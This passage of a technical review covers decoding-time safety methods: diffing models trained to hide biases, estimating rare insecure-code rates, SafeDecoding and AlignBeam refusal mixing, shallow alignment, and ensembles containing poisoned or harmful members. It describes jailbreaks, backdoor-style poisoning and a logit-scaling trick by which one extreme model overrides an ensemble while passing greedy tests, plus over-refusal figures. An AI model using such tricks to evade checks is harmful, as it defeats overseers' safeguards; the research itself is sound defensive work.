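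Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this trade-off by not generating any text. They argue that if a telling token starts with a very low probability, the amplification needed to make it appear might first make the output incoherent. Their method runs both copies on ordinary web text, records the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and ranks them by how often they were recorded. About 1,000 samples of 30 tokens each are enough.

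Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 unusual biases and then to hide them. One bias was a tendency to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and "chocolate" was among the boosted tokens. With Spanish and multilingual text, the boosted tokens included colour words, which matched a bias that applied only in Spanish. Overall, they found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. But they already knew the biases when they made these matches, and some of the tokens, such as "math" and "Tech", are vague enough to fit many explanations. An auditor who didn't know the biases would get useful hints but would still need to work out, for example, what the model does with chocolate.

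Amplifying what training changed may not require a copy of the model from before training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies logit differences to expose hidden behaviours in 56 models trained not to confess to them. The method also works when the reference is a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model. That would help outside auditors, since companies rarely release their base models.

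### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

We can't tell how common a behaviour is from a single amplified sample. But if we know how the failure rate changes with the strength of amplification, we can work backwards to the rate in the unamplified model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this for insecure code.

The main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to compare secret tokens safely. A careless comparison takes slightly longer for some inputs than others, which can leak information about the secret. Typically, neither the fine-tuned model nor the original makes this mistake in 2,000 attempts, which is too few to tell whether the fine-tuning helped.

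ALE samples from a point on the path defined by the two models' logits where the mistake is common enough to count. Let $t$ be the position on this path and $P(t)$ the failure rate there, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. Differentiating that sum and dividing by $P(t)$ gives the slope of the log failure rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log P(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(y) \;\middle|\; y \text{ is a failure}\right]$$

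The slope equals the average rate at which the failing answers' log-probabilities change along the path. The program can calculate this rate for each answer from the token probabilities it used to generate that answer. One batch of samples therefore gives both the failure rate and its slope, and a straight line through that point with that slope gives an estimate of the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

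For a single choice between two outcomes, the odds rule makes the log-odds exactly linear along the path, and when failures are rare, the log failure rate nearly equals the log-odds. For answers of many tokens, linearity is only an observed pattern. The line bends when failures become very common, so ALE has to sample before that point. To find a suitable point, it first measures how far the distribution has moved in KL divergence, which doesn't require labeled answers.

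In the main example, a batch of 1,024 answers contained 124 failures. Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates that they could also measure directly, some close to one in 100,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled answers plus an unlabelled scan, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

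Some estimates erred on the cautious side, including one that was five times too high, but another was only an eighth of the true rate. Estimation was hardest when the amplified model failed in different ways from the target model. In one such case, the amplified sample contained none of the failing programs found by direct measurement. A standard alternative, which reweights the sampled failures by their probability under the target model, gave about 1% of the true rate. ALE's estimate was only 31% too high, though it relied on unseen failures following the same line as the observed ones.

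All of these tests used one model family and short pieces of code, with fixed prompts and clear rules for what counts as a failure. Harmful conversation is more varied, so the estimates may be less accurate there.

### A component that passes its tests

A model that gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times will get through a test of 1,000 answers without a failure about 90% of the time. It may be safe enough for many uses on its own, but the safety of a combination that includes it depends on where the tendency to give bad answers came from and how strongly the formula weights that tendency.

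Blending the model with its earlier version, at $\lambda$ below 1, weakens both the bad tendencies that training introduced and the protections it added. Extrapolation, at $\lambda$ above 1, strengthens both. The medical advice study used a setting of only 1.3, and the later version of contrastive decoding reaches $\lambda = 2$ at $\beta = 1$. A combination at such strengths could fail regularly even though both components had passed.

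An offset can do the same at a strength of 1 if the large model starts from a higher rate. Suppose training raised a small model's rate of some bad answer from one in a million to one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase in the odds. If the large base model gives that answer once in 1,000 times, the offset raises its rate to about 9%. The expert would still look safe in testing, because its bad answers are too rare to show up in most tests, and the large base model would look nearly as safe.

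Developers should therefore test the combination at the strength they plan to use. Amplifying the expert against its earlier version beforehand could reveal a problem while it is still rare, and ALE could then roughly estimate how often it occurs. Finding no problem would be reassuring about what training changed, but not about faults that both versions share or a backdoor that doesn't leak.

The same kind of arithmetic can also weaken the safety training of open-weight models. Reichherzer and colleagues note, however, that anyone able to run their method already has the less safe version.

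## Mixing a safe model into an unsafe specialist

Developers often turn a general model into a specialist by training it further on medical, legal or financial text. This can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the new text is harmless. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on maths problems raised the share only to 3.3%, and Gemma 1.1 7B's share barely changed after either kind of training.

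Results for medical models also vary. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 5.60 for safety and its medical version scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made three models less safe but one safer.

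General safety tests can miss a specialist's unsafe behavior in its own field. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three specialists built on Llama 2. None complied with any of 100 openly harmful requests from AdvBench, but they complied with 8% to 29% of harmful requests from their own fields.

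One possible repair is to run an aligned model beside the specialist and average their next-token probabilities. In practice, this can lower the risk well below the average of the two models' risks, which is what theory predicts for a linear pool. This is partly because of how the program picks each token and partly because refusals depend heavily on their first few words.

### SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding, an early method of this kind, strengthens the opening of an answer and then leaves the model alone. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, made a safer copy of a model by training it on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of each answer, the program considers only tokens that both versions rank highly. It gives each one the score

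$$p_{\text{original}}(v) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{safer}}(v) - p_{\text{original}}(v)\big)$$

With Xu and colleagues' setting of $\alpha = 3$, the formula equals three times the safer copy's probability minus twice the original's. It therefore extrapolates beyond the safer copy, like the amplification in the previous section, but with probabilities instead of logits.

Suppose a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) leads the original model to give "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the safer copy gives them 0.75 and 0.25. SafeDecoding then scores "Sure" at 0.35 and "Sorry" at 0.65. It picks "Sorry", even though both models give "Sure" the higher probability, because the extra training raised the probability of "Sorry".

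Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against the chat model Vicuna-7B between 40% and 100% of the time. SafeDecoding cut these success rates to between 0% and 9%, and answers took 7% longer to generate. Vicuna's score for general conversation fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10, though that test doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### How AlignBeam mixes two models

SafeDecoding needs two models with the same vocabulary. Chawla and colleagues designed AlignBeam for specialists whose vocabulary differs from that of the available aligned model, which they call the anchor. Their anchor was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. AlignBeam works in four steps:

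1. It takes the anchor's 50 most probable next tokens, converts each to text and looks up that text in the specialist's vocabulary. If the specialist would need several tokens for the same text, AlignBeam by default drops it. This affects about 12% of the anchor's tokens when the models come from different families.
2. For each remaining token $v$, it computes $\alpha\,p_{\text{anchor}}(v) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{specialist}}(v)$, usually with $\alpha = 0.5$, and normalises the results.
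3. It starts three separate answers with the three most probable tokens. It then extends each answer with the most probable token under the average, until it has mixed $N$ tokens, usually six.
4. The specialist finishes all three answers alone. A small judge model rates each for harm from 1 to 5, and AlignBeam returns the safest.

The average is a linear pool restricted to the anchor's top 50 tokens, so the specialist can't use any other token while the mixing lasts.

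Dropping tokens reduces refusals when a refusal would begin with one of them. On the maths model DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, keeping the first piece of each split token raised refusals on AdvBench from 80.6% to 93.8%.

### Why an average can produce a refusal

This invented example shows the first token of a reply to a harmful request, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Token | Anchor | Specialist | Average |
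|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.185 |
| "The" | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| "Step" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.155 |

If the program samples from the average, it in effect samples from the specialist half the time, so about half the answers begin with something other than "Sorry". If it takes the most probable token, every answer begins with "Sorry". This greedy decoding discards the half of the probability on other openings but doesn't make the average itself any safer.

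In general, the average ranks "Sorry" above "Sure" when

$$\alpha\,\big(p_{\text{anchor}}(\text{Sorry}) - p_{\text{anchor}}(\text{Sure})\big) > (1-\alpha)\,\big(p_{\text{specialist}}(\text{Sure}) - p_{\text{specialist}}(\text{Sorry})\big)$$

With equal weights, the model with the larger gap between the two tokens determines which token ranks higher. In the example, the anchor's gap is 0.93 and the specialist's is 0.32, so "Sorry" remains the top token at any anchor weight $\alpha$ above about 0.26.

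An aligned model can easily have the larger gap, because refusals tend to start with a few stock phrases, while harmful answers can start in many ways. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

AlignBeam's results fit this explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, refusals on AdvBench rose from 17.5% without mixing to 41.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 81.0% at 0.25 and 94.4% at 0.5, then levelled off. If AlignBeam had sampled a single opening token and that token had determined whether the model refused, refusals would have risen roughly linearly with $\alpha$, reaching only about 37% at 0.25. The anchor's shortlist and the judge may account for some of the difference.

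Greedy decoding can also turn a near tie between a harmful answer and a refusal into a harmful answer every time. If the specialist gives "Sure" 0.99 and "Sorry" 0.01, while the anchor gives them 0.10 and 0.90, averaging gives "Sure" 0.545. Sampling would then produce a refusal 45.5% of the time, but greedy decoding never would. This may matter especially for specialists, since Gan, Li and Luo (2026) argue in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* that specialists can write harmful answers in their own field with high confidence.

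### Results for five models

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, without and with AlignBeam. A response counts as a refusal if it contains one of a list of standard phrases.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
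| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
| Average | 38.1 → 91.5 | 25.9 → 76.4 | 19.5 → 21.0 |

The method also worked on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where AdvBench refusals rose from 16.4% to 87.3% with the same 3B anchor.

Chawla and colleagues describe the rise in refusals as a lower bound on the true gain in safety, but the gain was smaller when they measured it with judge models. The average share of answers judged harmful fell from 33.5% to 2.8% on AdvBench and from 45.8% to 10.8% on HarmBench. These drops are smaller than the rises in refusals because the judges, as in the proxy tuning comparison, classified the unmodified models' incoherent text as harmless.

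AlignBeam did little against WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the anchor controls only the first few tokens, while these attacks can introduce the harm later. They attribute the finance model's fall in refusals to politely worded refusals that the phrase list misses, but the judge also rated slightly fewer of its answers harmless (43.2% before, 41.4% after).

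Another likely reason is that the disguises also work on the anchor. When Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training, the share of harmless answers on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. For a version of that model fine-tuned for wealth management, the share fell from 81.4% to 62.9%, although it rose from 75.7% to 85.0% on Sorry-Bench. Mixing in a less cautious anchor can therefore reduce the safety that the other model already had.

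The wealth-management model is also the study's clearest test of eroded safety. Chawla and colleagues classify the medical and finance models in the table as base models and say the maths model never learned to refuse. For these three, AlignBeam mostly added refusal behaviour the models had never had.

### The anchor's faults carry over

Refusals of harmless requests rose as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. The 40.0% figure may be too high, because XSTest's 450 prompts include some harmful ones that a model should refuse, and a separate run with the same settings gave 24.4%. But refusals also rose on 100 harmless requests, from 10% to 26%.

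The anchor's quality affects both how often the mixture answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. When Qwen2.5-7B-Base was the model to be made safe, the mixture with a 7B anchor refused 94.6% of HarmBench's standard requests and 40.0% of XSTest. With a 0.5B anchor, it refused only 70.7% of HarmBench but 78.9% of XSTest. The smaller anchor was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and no value of $\alpha$ could correct this.

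A specialist can be repaired without much over-refusal. Chhabra and colleagues changed the specialist's weights instead, to strengthen an internal direction linked to refusal that they had measured in the original aligned model. In a finance version of Gemma 2 9B, this cut compliance with harmful finance requests from 72% to 7% and raised refusals of ordinary instructions by only 1.3 percentage points. However, ordinary instructions are an easier test of over-refusal than XSTest, and the method needs access to the original aligned model and to the specialist's weights.

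Mixing hardly affected specialist skills in Chawla and colleagues' tests. The maths model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.0% to 76.6%. But they measured this with one answer per question, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the anchor, whereas the large safety gains came from a different setting.

Mixing for the whole answer can do far more damage. When Gan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to guide the specialist Mathstral-7B at every token, with the confidence-weighted linear pool described earlier, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In 84.8% of the wrong responses, the text contained the correct answer, but Qwen3 had overridden the specialist's signal to stop, and the extra text ended with a different number. Llama-3.1-8B overrode the signal just as often, yet accuracy fell only to 76.1%, so the damage is hard to predict. AlignBeam should largely avoid this problem because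 the specialist normally determines where its own answer ends.

### Is it the anchor or the search?

AlignBeam generates three answers and picks one, so some of its benefit could come from selecting among several answers. To test this, Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with its base model, which is the same size but has no alignment training. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

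| Anchor | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | HarmBench, contextual | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| Unaligned 3B | 69.4 | 52.1 | 38.7 | 35.2 |
| Aligned 3B | 94.4 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 61.4 |

Alignment training added 25 to 40 points. Chawla and colleagues credit the rest to the search, but two of their other experiments make this doubtful. When they kept the three starts and the judge but mixed no further tokens, AdvBench refusals reached only 30.4%. Removing the judge but keeping the mixing raised AdvBench refusals from 94.4% to 97.9%. The judge mainly reduced over-refusal, from 46.4% to 40.0% on XSTest.

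A more likely explanation is that the unaligned anchor refuses too. Base models from this family can refuse harmful requests fairly often, and Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench's requests by itself. The anchor also receives a two-line safety instruction, and removing it lowered the aligned anchor's refusal rate on HarmBench from 80.2% to 66.5%. Llama-3.1-8B seems unable to use such an instruction directly, since a safety prompt slightly lowered its refusal rate, from 16.9% to 14.3% across AdvBench and HarmBench. The anchor's ability to follow instructions may therefore contribute as much as its tendency to refuse.

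The search also causes most of the slowdown. With three answers and a judge, generation was about five times slower for Llama-3.1-8B. A single answer with three mixed tokens took about twice as long as normal and kept roughly 80% of the safety gain.

### Refusing and then complying

DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct showed the clearest return to unsafe behaviour. With six mixed tokens, it began with a refusal supplied by the anchor, then gave the harmful answer. Chawla and colleagues had to mix 20 tokens to make this much rarer, and it still sometimes happened. They explain that the model's maths training gave it no examples of what should follow a sentence like "I cannot help with that".

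Base models, which have had no safety training, also tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Qi and colleagues gave base models harmful requests and made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Writers rarely apologise for being unable to do something and then do it, so the models had already learned this pattern from ordinary text.

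Starting every answer with a fixed refusal worked about as well as AlignBeam on some tests. Chawla and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and let the model continue from there. The model refused 97.7% of AdvBench's requests and 82.0% of HarmBench's standard ones, slightly more than with AlignBeam. It also refused 29% of the 100 harmless requests, compared with 26% with AlignBeam. These rates must count only the text after the fixed opening, or they would all be 100%. This approach would irritate users, because even the answers to harmless questions would start with a refusal.

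Refusal counts can hide the problem, as with the credit card answer described earlier. Xu and colleagues report that 31 of 250 responses with SafeDecoding refused at first and then agreed. Such reversals are harder to see in AlignBeam because of a further safeguard. If the mixed tokens open with a standard refusal, the specialist can add at most $N + 20$ more tokens, or 26 when $N$ is 6. This limit is sensible in deployment, but with it in place, the high refusal rates don't show that the specialists would keep refusing in a longer answer.

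### Why so few tokens are enough

In a test by Chawla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B with $\alpha = 0.85$, mixing three tokens raised AdvBench refusals to 92.7%, and mixing 20 raised them only to 97.3%. Going from three tokens to 20 also raised over-refusal on a set of difficult harmless requests from 22.7% to 32.4%.

Qi and colleagues had already found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. In harmful answers, the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of an aligned model and its base model was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, for both Llama 2 and Gemma. Once an answer has begun harmfully, the aligned model therefore continues it much as the base model would. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given the first 40, it did so 57.0% of the time.

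This also helps explain why specialist training weakens refusals so easily. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens during the dialogue training described earlier, compliance with harmful requests rose to 3.2% instead of 23.4%. The model learned to summarise almost as well, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why safety training concentrates on the opening of a response. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model may give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.99 once the refusal is under way, which makes the push on the first word 95 times as strong. The proof assumes that later tokens are almost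 certain. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities rise sharply after the opening but level off at around 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker in real models.

The same pattern has since appeared in diffusion language models, which start from a masked or noisy answer and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that their refusals are concentrated in the first 8% of these steps and in roughly the first 2% to 8% of positions.

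### Safety that lasts beyond the opening

Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The share of harmful results fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were supplied.

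Several newer methods have a similar aim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to stay far from the base model's distribution throughout their responses to harmful requests, while changing little on general tasks. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the request. The effect of safety training spreads over that assessment and peaks near the decision. An anchor with lasting safety might make it worthwhile to mix more tokens, because the anchor would still push towards a refusal after a bad start.

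Even ordinary aligned models seem to represent harm internally late in an answer, although their output doesn't show it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew clearer the further into the answer they were inserted. The state at ordinary tokens carried a much weaker signal. This suggests that an anchor could be useful for checking an answer well after the anchor's next-token probabilities have stopped helping.

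Reasoning models probably don't avoid this problem by thinking before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that the thinking rarely changes whether a model refuses or complies. In four open models, a simple classifier predicted the decision from the internal state at the first thinking token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of the thinking, repeated continuations from the same point nearly always reached the same outcome. Switching thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

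But a classifier given only the first thinking token, without the internal state behind it, did little better than chance. In reasoning models, mixing the first few tokens would change the start of the thinking, which may have little influence on whether the model refuses. A method like AlignBeam might therefore have to act at the start of the final answer, when the model's choice to refuse or comply is usually already fixed.

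## Averaging a group of models when one is harmful

When many developers contribute models to a group, one may be harmful without the other developers knowing. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on different kinds of data. They added a sixth copy trained to give wrong or unsafe answers, and made two versions of it using different training methods.

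They combined the models' next-token predictions in two ways. One gives every model the same weight. The other is a mild form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts the worst-performing model's logits from the best-performing model's, multiplies the difference by 0.2, and adds it to the best model's logits. The table shows scores in percent, with and without the harmful model.

| Test | Average of five | With version 1 | With version 2 | Contrast among five | With version 1 | With version 2 |
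|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot | 49.9 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| SafetyBench | 73.2 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 44.0 | 63.3 | 69.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.2 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 59.6 | 68.4 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| MMLU-redux | 28.2 | 27.2 | 29.1 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| HumanEval | 82.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 79.3 |

CocoNot measures how often a model declines requests that it shouldn't fulfil, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. MMLU-redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam.

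### Why the average held up

Adding a harmful model barely changed the averaged group's scores. The largest drop on any of the study's ten tests was 4.5 points, on CocoNot, which is close to the most that chance alone would usually produce with 1,000 requests. By comparison, a system that routes each request to a single model fell from 61.3% to about 18% on that test when either version of the harmful model was added.

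Yang and colleagues attribute this to each model's small weight in the average. We can check how much protection the average gave by comparing it with a simpler system in which the harmful model writes one answer in six and the original group writes the rest. The table shows this comparison for version 2.

| Test | Average of five | Version 2 alone | Version 2 writes one answer in six | Average of six |
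|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot | 49.9 | 4.0 | 42.3 | 45.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.2 | 17.2 | 51.4 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 82.9 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 85.0 |

Version 2 solved no HumanEval programming problems by itself, yet adding it didn't lower the group's score. The other five models presumably outweighed it at most tokens where it went wrong. Averaging gave less protection on CocoNot, where the group still lost more than half of what the simpler system would have lost. The original group declined only half of these requests, which may explain the difference, since one added model can decide the outcome when the others are almost evenly split between refusing and complying.

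The scores that rose probably don't show that the harmful model helped. Yang and colleagues gave every model a weight of 1/3, so the weights sum to 5/3 for five models and 2 for six. If the program applied these weights to logits without rescaling them, adding any sixth model would have made the group's most likely tokens even more likely, which often improves accuracy.

### Why the contrastive rule was fragile

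The contrastive rule gives the best model a weight of 1.2 and the worst a weight of −0.2, and ignores the rest. A harmful model's influence therefore depends on its rank. If it ranks first, the rule magnifies whatever it does. If it ranks last, the rule pushes the output away from it. If it ranks in between, it has no effect.

Yang and colleagues took their methods from a software library. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the library ranks the models by their scores on a development set, a separate batch of questions from the same test. On TruthfulQA, version 2 by itself got 17.2% of the questions right, compared with 58.0% for the original Qwen model. It almost certainly ranked last, so the rule must have subtracted it. The group's score still fell from 49.4% to 36.0%.

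The drop on TruthfulQA therefore can't come from the rule selecting the harmful model as the best and magnifying it. The size of the weight doesn't explain the drop either, because the subtracted model has one sixth of the best model's weight, while in the average the harmful model has one fifth of the other five models' combined weight. The sign of the weight seems to matter more. A model trained to give wrong answers still contains knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and many facts, which an average benefits from but a contrast subtracts, as it did in the earlier maths tests.

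For example, suppose the best model gives the right digit a probability of 60% and a wrong digit 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The contrast raises these odds to the power 1.2, then divides the result by the subtracted model's odds raised to the power 0.2. The wrong digit becomes more likely than the right one if the subtracted model's odds on the right digit exceed $1.5^6$, which is about 11 to 1. A harmful model that is good at arithmetic could easily give the right digit odds that high.

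This could explain some of the drop on GSM8K. The two harmful versions alone solved 30.3% and 34.8% of the maths problems, about the same as the original Qwen model's 33.1%, but the contrastive group with version 2 solved only 22.0%. All of these scores are suspiciously low for Qwen models, though. Yang and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, which probably cut many solutions short, so part of the drop may come from longer answers.

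Subtracting the harmful model helped on the two safety tests, which measured the faults that model had. With version 2, the contrastive group's score rose from 51.9% to 55.6% on CocoNot and from 44.0% to 69.9% on SafetyBench.

The more dangerous possibility is that a harmful model ranks first, which is plausible when the ranking test doesn't detect the harm. Version 1 by itself scored 71.7% on SafetyBench, nearly as high as the original model's 74.9%, but it declined only 6.0% of CocoNot's requests, while the original declined 53.1%. A developer who ranked models by SafetyBench, or by a test of skill, could give such a model a weight of 1.2.

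### A robust group can still be a poor one

Before the harmful model was added, averaging scored only 28.2% on MMLU-redux, where guessing would score about 25% and the original Qwen model scored 61.3%. On DS-1000, a test of data-science programming, the original model scored 80.3%, averaging scored 18.6%, and the contrastive rule scored zero. Merging the five models' weights into one network gave 62% to 68% on MMLU-redux, so the models hadn't lost their knowledge.

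Scores on MMLU-redux changed little, but they were already near chance and had little room to fall, so this isn't evidence that averaging resists a harmful model. Tests such as TruthfulQA and HumanEval provide better evidence because the average did reasonably well on them to begin with.

Feng and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a group of three specialised models, none of them harmful. On maths, the best single model scored 77.4%, averaging scored 58.7% and the contrastive rule scored 44.2%. On code, the scores were 55.3%, 48.2% and 11.4%, in the same order. The three were close only on safety, at 58.6%, 56.3% and 60.2%. Someone choosing between these systems would have to decide whether protection against a harmful member is worth a large loss of skill, when a single trusted model might be both safe and skilled.

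### Diluting a poisoned model with a clean one

If averaging can override a harmful minority of models, averaging with a clean model might also reduce the faults of a single larger one. In *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 13B on 300 questions and phrases paired with insulting answers. They then averaged its logits with those of an ordinary Llama 2 7B, which had not been trained on the insults.

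The table shows how many output tokens matched the planted answers for a heavily poisoned model and for one with a third as much poisoned training. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and its scores, in percent, are for the heavily poisoned model.

| Clean model's weight | Match, heavy poisoning | Match, light poisoning | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.9 | 8.6 | 40.3 |
| 20% | 59.1 | 6.1 | 38.9 |
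| 40% | 43.5 | 2.9 | 36.3 |
| 60% | 9.9 | 0.5 | 35.2 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 30.7 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 27.0 |

Giving the clean model a small weight did little against heavy poisoning. The match fell sharply only when the clean model had more than half the weight, and it nearly disappeared only at 80%. At that weight, the combination had lost almost three quarters of the larger model's advantage on LogiQA. These results are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues, whose harmful model had only a sixth of the weight.

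Light poisoning was easier to dilute. At a clean weight of 40%, the combination kept about a third of the lightly poisoned model's matches but more than two thirds of the heavily poisoned model's. This is likely because more training on the insults raised the probability the model assigned to them, so the clean model needed more weight to offset it.

A much smaller clean model was less effective. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B to leak private details such as email addresses, then averaged it with the 160-million-parameter Pythia. Giving the small model 60% of the weight reduced the leak count only from 0.43 to 0.28. Giving it 80% reduced the count to 0.06, but accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 84.2% to 72.7%. At a higher sampling temperature, about half of the leaks remained even when the small model had 80% of the weight.

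They also tried having the poisoned model generate the first two tokens and the clean model generate the rest. This removed nearly all the planted text and did not seem to reduce skill. But the scores on LogiQA and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, were identical to the poisoned model's, which suggests that the answers were short enough for the poisoned model to generate them in full. The schedule would also be a bad choice for harmful requests, because the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses.

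### How extreme logits defeat an average

A small weight limits a model's influence on an average of logits only if its logits are moderate. Suppose that five safe models each begin a reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and that a sixth model prefers "Sure". The logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" is $\log 99 \approx 4.6$ for each safe model, or about 23 for all five together. If the harmful model's difference in favour of "Sure" is $g$, the averaged difference is

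$$\frac{g - 5\log 99}{6}$$

"Sure" becomes the more likely token once $g$ exceeds 23.

| Harmful model's logit difference | Its probability of "Sorry" | "Sure" after averaging logits | "Sure" after averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 17.4% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| 23 | about $10^{-10}$ | 50% | 17.5% |
| 40 | about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | 94.5% | 17.5% |

Averaging logits is safer than averaging probabilities if the harmful model is only fairly confident, but much more dangerous if it is extremely confident. The harmful model contributes only one-sixth of the total probability in an average of probabilities, but in an average of logits it can prevent the refusal by making "Sorry" improbable enough.

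Ordinary models can produce a difference of 23. In an example from contrastive decoding, a small model's logit for the "NetMessage" token was roughly 30 below its highest logit. An attacker could also produce extreme logits by multiplying all of a model's logits by 10. The top-ranked token would stay the same, so a test with greedy decoding would show nothing unusual.

It isn't clear whether the *Among Us* experiments averaged logits or probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe averaging logits. Feng and colleagues describe the *MoCo* library's method as averaging next-token probabilities, but the library's package page describes it as merging logits. If the experiments averaged probabilities, we can't infer from their results how well an average of logits would resist a harmful member.

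The odds that the harmful models must place on "Sure" for it to win fall as their total weight grows. If that weight is $w$, their odds must exceed $99^{(1-w)/w}$. With six equally weighted models, the threshold is nearly ten billion to 1 for one harmful model, 9,801 to 1 for each of two, and 99 to 1 for each of three. It is also 99 to 1 for a single harmful model with half of the total weight.

Yang and colleagues didn't test averaging with unequal weights or with several harmful members. They did increase the number of harmful members in routing and debate systems, where adding five lowered scores by 88% on CocoNot and 52% on TruthfulQA. Nor did they test averaging with a member that behaves well except on rare prompts, where it is extremely confident. Such a member could pass ordinary safety tests and still control the group when its prompt appears. (Consensus sampling, unlike averaging,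 comes with guarantees against a harmful minority.)

A simple precaution would be to set a minimum, say one in 10,000, on the probability each model can give a token. In the example, this would limit "Sure" to about 9% however extreme the harmful model's logits were. But it would also weaken the safe models' ability to rule out a harmful token, since the same minimum would apply to them.

### Reacting to extreme confidence

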